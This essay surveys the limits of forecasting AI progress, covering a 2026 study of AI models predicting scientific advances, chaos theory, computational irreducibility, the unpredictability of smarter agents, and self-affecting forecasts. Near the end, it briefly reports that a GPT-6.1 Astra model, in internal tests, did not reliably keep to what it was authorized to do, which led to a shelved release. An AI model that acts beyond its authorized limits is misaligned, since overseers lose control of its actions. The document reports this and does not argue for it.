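*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether it is easier to predict that an advance will happen than to predict how. They turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions for six AI models. Some questions asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, and others asked which of four approaches would achieve it. The models also had to propose approaches of their own and predict dates.

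The results seem at first to contradict the idea that predicting how an advance will happen is harder than predicting whether it will. GPT-5.4 picked the right approach 79 percent of the time for advances that came after its training data ended, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49 percent of the time, less than the 57 percent it would have scored by always answering "no".

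However, the multiple-choice questions included the real discovery among the options. When the six models had to propose an approach themselves, GPT-5.4 did best, with answers that scored 3.3 out of 10 for how closely they matched what the scientists had done. That result is broadly consistent with Popper's argument.

The yes-or-no questions were also very narrow. One was whether drugs that act on an opioid receptor in a particular way would strengthen morphine and fentanyl in mice without affecting breathing or the heart. Because such a question already specifies much of how an advance would work, it is a poor test of broader forecasts, such as whether anyone will develop a safer painkiller. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50 percent on advances from before its training data ended, so the answers lying in the future cannot be the only reason it failed.

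All six models predicted dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months. Part of this error comes from how Wu and colleagues chose the questions, because they included only advances that had happened by March 2026. A forecaster who sensibly allowed for long delays would predict dates that were too late on average for these advances, since any that took longer were excluded. The error may also reflect the common tendency to underestimate progress.

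### Chaos and averages

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found a limit on prediction that would hold even if nobody ever discovered anything new. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), he studied systems that follow fixed rules, stay within bounds and never exactly repeat themselves. He showed that such systems are ordinarily unstable, so two almost identical starting states can develop into very different ones. Since every measurement contains some error, nobody can tell which of the two states the system started in. He illustrated this with three equations for the movement of a heated fluid. Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* quotes his conclusion about the weather, that "precise very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent".

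Pinball is a simpler example. AI Impacts calculates that the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, so an initial uncertainty the width of an atom becomes about two centimetres, roughly the size of the disks. Measuring the starting position five times more accurately would let a player predict only one more bounce.

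Lorenz (1975) reported in *Climatic Predictability* that small errors double every two to four days in computer weather models. Air movements too small for the models to represent cause temperature errors of about one degree after a day or so. If those errors then double every three days, they reach 16 degrees less than two weeks later, and by then a guess based on the season would be as accurate. Errors grow more slowly as they get larger, and Lorenz put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at a few weeks.

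Lorenz pointed out that climate, though it is an average, is also unpredictable far enough ahead, because averaging cannot make an irregular series repeat itself. But averages may remain predictable for longer. He suggested that yearly averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred.

A slow-moving part of a system can make its averages predictable. Sea surface temperature, for example, affects the weather and usually changes more slowly, so it may help to forecast a season's average weather. Lorenz also distinguished forecasts of what the climate will be from conditional forecasts, such as how it would change if carbon dioxide doubled.

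Predicting the loss that a given method will reach with a given amount of compute is a fairly good counterpart to the conditional forecast. AI also has slow-moving parts, since data centres take a long time to build and next year's supply of compute is partly known. The comparison is weaker for the growth of capabilities over time. Weather stays within bounds and meteorologists can compare many winters, but the history of AI has happened only once, and a measure such as the time horizon has no fixed range to which it returns. Its growth rate is the part most likely to be stable, but that seems to have risen in 2024.

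Lorenz described some systems as almost intransitive, meaning their averages hold steady for a long time and then shift to different values without any obvious slow cause. He mentioned the conjecture that ice ages and the warm periods between them are an example. Someone with records from only one warm period would mistake its average for a permanent one. METR's record, which begins in 2019, is too short to show whether the recent growth rate is normal or temporary.

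It is also unclear whether AI progress is chaotic. In a chaotic system, a small error grows by a roughly constant factor each period. The errors in forecasts of technology costs grew much more slowly. In the example of a measure that doubles every year, the error in the logarithm of the level was about five times as large for forecasts sixteen years ahead as for forecasts one year ahead. If the error had doubled with each additional year, it would have been about 33,000 times as large.

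J. Doyne Farmer, who co-wrote that study of costs, was also an early researcher on chaos. In *The Revolutionary Discovery of Chaos*, he agrees that chaos puts fundamental limits on prediction, but he still developed technology forecasts with stated margins of error.

Individual training runs are more sensitive to chance than overall trends are, because the random seed can determine whether a small model learns a skill. This limits how precisely anyone can forecast one model's skills, but nobody has shown a similar limit for the field's overall growth rate.

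Forecasters can still predict probabilities when a system is chaotic. *Predictability of Weather and Climate* (Palmer and Hagedorn, 2006) treats probability distributions as the basic quantities that weather and climate models should predict. Forecasters estimate these distributions by running a model many times from slightly different starting states. If it rains in 70 percent of the runs, they can forecast a 70 percent chance of rain.

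### Processes without a shortcut

Chaos prevents forecasters from predicting a process unless they know its exact starting state. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that even this knowledge is not enough for some processes. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no calculation can find its result in far fewer steps than the process itself takes. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he argues that almost all processes that are not obviously simple can carry out equally sophisticated computations. A forecaster's brain or computer is one more such process, so it cannot in general find the results of the others in far fewer steps than they take.

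Wolfram's best-known example is Rule 30, which acts on a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell takes the old colour of its left neighbour if the cell and its right neighbour were both white. Otherwise it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's old colour. Starting from a single black cell, this rule produces a highly irregular pattern. Nobody knows a way to find the middle cell of the millionth row that is much faster than working through the rows before it, but the irreducibility of Rule 30 is still a conjecture because no one has proved that such a shortcut doesn't exist.

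Coarse properties of the same process can be easy to predict. Suppose the starting row is endless and a coin toss sets each cell's colour. Every new cell either copies or reverses its left neighbour's colour, so it is still equally likely to be black or white. The new cells are independent because each one depends on a different left neighbour. The same reasoning applies to every later row. A forecaster can therefore predict, without running the process, that about 50 percent of 10,000 adjacent cells in the millionth row will be black, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

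Asking for less detail does not always make a forecast possible. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, even though the answer is only yes or no. Whether irreducibility prevents a forecast therefore depends on the property being forecast.

Nobody can write down a large model's final parameters without training it, so in that respect training may well be irreducible. But OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller runs. As the experiments on small networks showed, forecasters have found no comparable shortcut for skills that appear after a sharp break, though one may still exist. Wolfram's argument rules out exact predictions of some processes, but not probabilistic ones. A forecaster who cannot calculate a particular cell in Rule 30 can still correctly give it a 50 percent chance of being black.

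### Predicting a smarter agent

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's conclusion that when people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

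Yudkowsky, who wrote much of Arbital's material on AI, developed this into a more limited argument, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all its moves could have played as well by making those moves. Its programmers played much worse, so they could not have predicted them all. But they knew that the program was designed to win, and they could predict the result of a game better than the individual moves.

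The ratings used in chess make this concrete. On the Elo scale, a player who is *d* points stronger than an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. The expected score is 64 percent for a lead of 100 points, 91 percent for 400 and 99 percent for 800. As the stronger player improves, the result becomes more certain, while the weaker player finds the moves harder to foresee.

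Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. An observer estimates the probability that Deep Blue would make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The observer has exactly the same expectations about the next move of either program, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests that the program found something the observer missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

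The example also shows that calibration is not enough. If there are 20 legal moves, an observer can give each one a 5 percent chance and be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about chess. Ratings make it possible to give more informative probabilities for the result of a chess game. The question is whether forecasters can do the same for AI capabilities.

Capability forecasts usually predict which tasks a system will complete. Under Yudkowsky's argument, people can still make such predictions, but they cannot describe in advance how AI systems much smarter than them would do research, which matters for scenarios like AI 2027. Chess also makes predicting results look easier than it is, because a chess program has a known goal and a record of past games, and a strong enough player can reliably beat a weaker one. In research, the goal may be unreachable, as it was for Hilbert's method.

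Predictability also depends on the setting. In noughts and crosses, anyone can learn the best moves, so even a superhuman player would have no surprising good ones. Yudkowsky (2015) adds in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a chess novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board but can be confident about what it will not do outside the game. An AI agent with internet access has many more options, so its side effects are harder to bound than a chess program's.

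Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, turned the argument into a proof by contradiction in a paper on the unpredictability of AI. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict every decision it makes.

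The conclusion depends on the word "every". An observer who predicts each move of a 40-move game correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, has only about a 1.5 percent chance (0.9⁴⁰) of predicting all of them. Yampolskiy accepts that predictions can be better than chance.

His proof also assumes that the person works unaided. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that the programmer of a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid". Anyone with a copy of the program could run it to find the next move without understanding why the move is good. People who test finished AI systems can do the same, but those who forecast systems that nobody has built have no copy to run.

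### Forecasts that change what they predict

The arguments so far leave out the effect that forecasts may have on events. Laboratories and governments read AI forecasts and may act on them. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, describe this as performative prediction, in which a forecast affects the outcome it is about. Their example is software that predicts house prices. Its predictions influence what people pay, and those prices feed into later predictions.

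Nottingham's *the trouble with making predictions* describes the effect for a single planner. The planner estimates the chance that the current plan will succeed, finds it too low and makes a better plan. The original estimate may have been accurate for the first plan, but nobody will carry that plan out.

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability *p* that an AI system will cause a serious accident within a year. Companies take more care when the number is higher, so the actual probability is

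*g*(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p*.

If the forecaster publishes 60 percent, the actual chance falls to 30 percent. If the forecaster publishes 40 percent, the actual chance is also 40 percent, so the forecast is correct even after everyone has reacted to it. Such a forecast always exists if the actual probability *g*(*p*) changes continuously with the published probability *p*. The actual probability cannot be below the published one at *p* = 0 or above it at *p* = 1, so the two must be equal for at least one value of *p* from 0 to 1.

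A sudden reaction can break this rule. Suppose a government does nothing if the published chance is below 50 percent, and the actual chance is then 60 percent. If the published chance is 50 percent or higher, the government imposes controls that cut the actual chance to 10 percent. No published number can then be right. This problem applies only to published forecasts, since a forecaster who told nobody could correctly estimate the chance at 60 percent.

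Even when the forecast is public, the problem disappears if the government's threshold is uncertain. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 30 and 70 percent, the chance of controls rises gradually with the published number, and a forecast of about 43 percent is correct.

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show how such reactions can upset short-term forecasts. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model would reach the company's "critical" level of risk, and that it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release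 of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

These were mainly reactions to incidents and tests rather than to published forecasts, but the concern about the critical level was itself a prediction of what an unfinished model might be able to do. How much such decisions affect a forecast depends on what is being forecast. If time horizons double every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks would leave them about 8 percent lower than otherwise, far too little to detect in METR's data. A six-month stop would leave them lower by a factor of 2.8. For someone forecasting whether GPT-6.1 Astra would come out in October, OpenAI's decision determined the answer, however capable the model was. A GPT-6.2 Astra had a score on ARC-AGI-3 by November.

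### When politics decides

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that decisions like these will make AI forecasts worse. ("Alpha" is an investor's term for an advantage over the market.) In Nardo's view, some forecasters earned their reputations by taking straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously when technical progress mattered most. Politics, international relations, the economy and culture increasingly determine what happens, and those forecasters have a worse record of predicting these.

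Nardo's main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and the size of 2024's largest training run (about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP). But he also predicted a large surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, and neither happened as he expected. According to Nardo, *AI 2027* has a similar record. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but its prediction that China would bring its AI laboratories under central control by mid-2026 was wrong.

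Both examples come from Kokotajlo, whose record is less clear-cut than Nardo suggests. He foresaw the American restrictions on chip exports to China, which were a political event, though he did not foresee their date. Technical forecasts have also often failed, as they did in contests to predict benchmark scores.

Nardo also observes that AI 2027 was less precise than the earlier forecast, although it looked two years ahead instead of five and a team had worked on it for months. AI 2027 gives wide ranges of dates, and its forecasts depend on whether laboratories agree to slow down. Nardo attributes this to the growing importance of politics. But a single detailed story can be precise without being likely to be right, so the forecasters may instead have become more honest about what they did not know.

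According to Nardo, the AI Futures Project treats political reactions as something its model takes as given rather than predicts. That makes its dates conditional forecasts of the kind Popper accepted. To turn them into unconditional ones, someone has to supply the missing probability. Suppose an AI system has a 70 percent chance of reaching some level by a certain date if nobody slows down and a 20 percent chance if laboratories pause. With a chance *q* of a pause, the overall probability is

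0.7 × (1 − *q*) + 0.2 × *q*.

This gives 55 percent if *q* is 30 percent. If politics is so hard to predict that *q* could reasonably be anything from 10 to 60 percent, the answer ranges from 65 down to 40 percent, even though the technical forecasts stay the same.

### Whether probabilities are possible

A forecaster in that position might choose the midpoint of the range. *Should you go with your best guess?* presents a case against doing so. When many considerations conflict, the evidence may give no reason to weigh them one way rather than another, and any single number is then arbitrary. On this view, an indeterminate belief, which a range of probabilities can represent, is more rational. This goes further than the usual advice to distrust exact numbers, because it implies that no amount of careful thought would reveal the right one.

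This argument comes closest to making probabilities impossible in general, but it still leaves the forecaster with information. A range of 40 to 65 percent excludes 5 percent and 95 percent. A forecaster with that range can accept a bet that is worth taking whenever the chance is above 20 percent, without settling on a single number. The range would be useless only if it stretched from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent. Its width depends on the question and the date, and neither Popper's logic nor Lorenz's mathematics implies that it must be that wide for AI.

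Popper's argument rules out certainty about the course of AI wherever the outcome depends on discoveries that nobody has made. Nobody can describe those discoveries in full beforehand, and no unaided person can predict every move of a much smarter agent. But no one has proved a comparable limit on how precisely people can forecast a benchmark score, a growth rate or a date.
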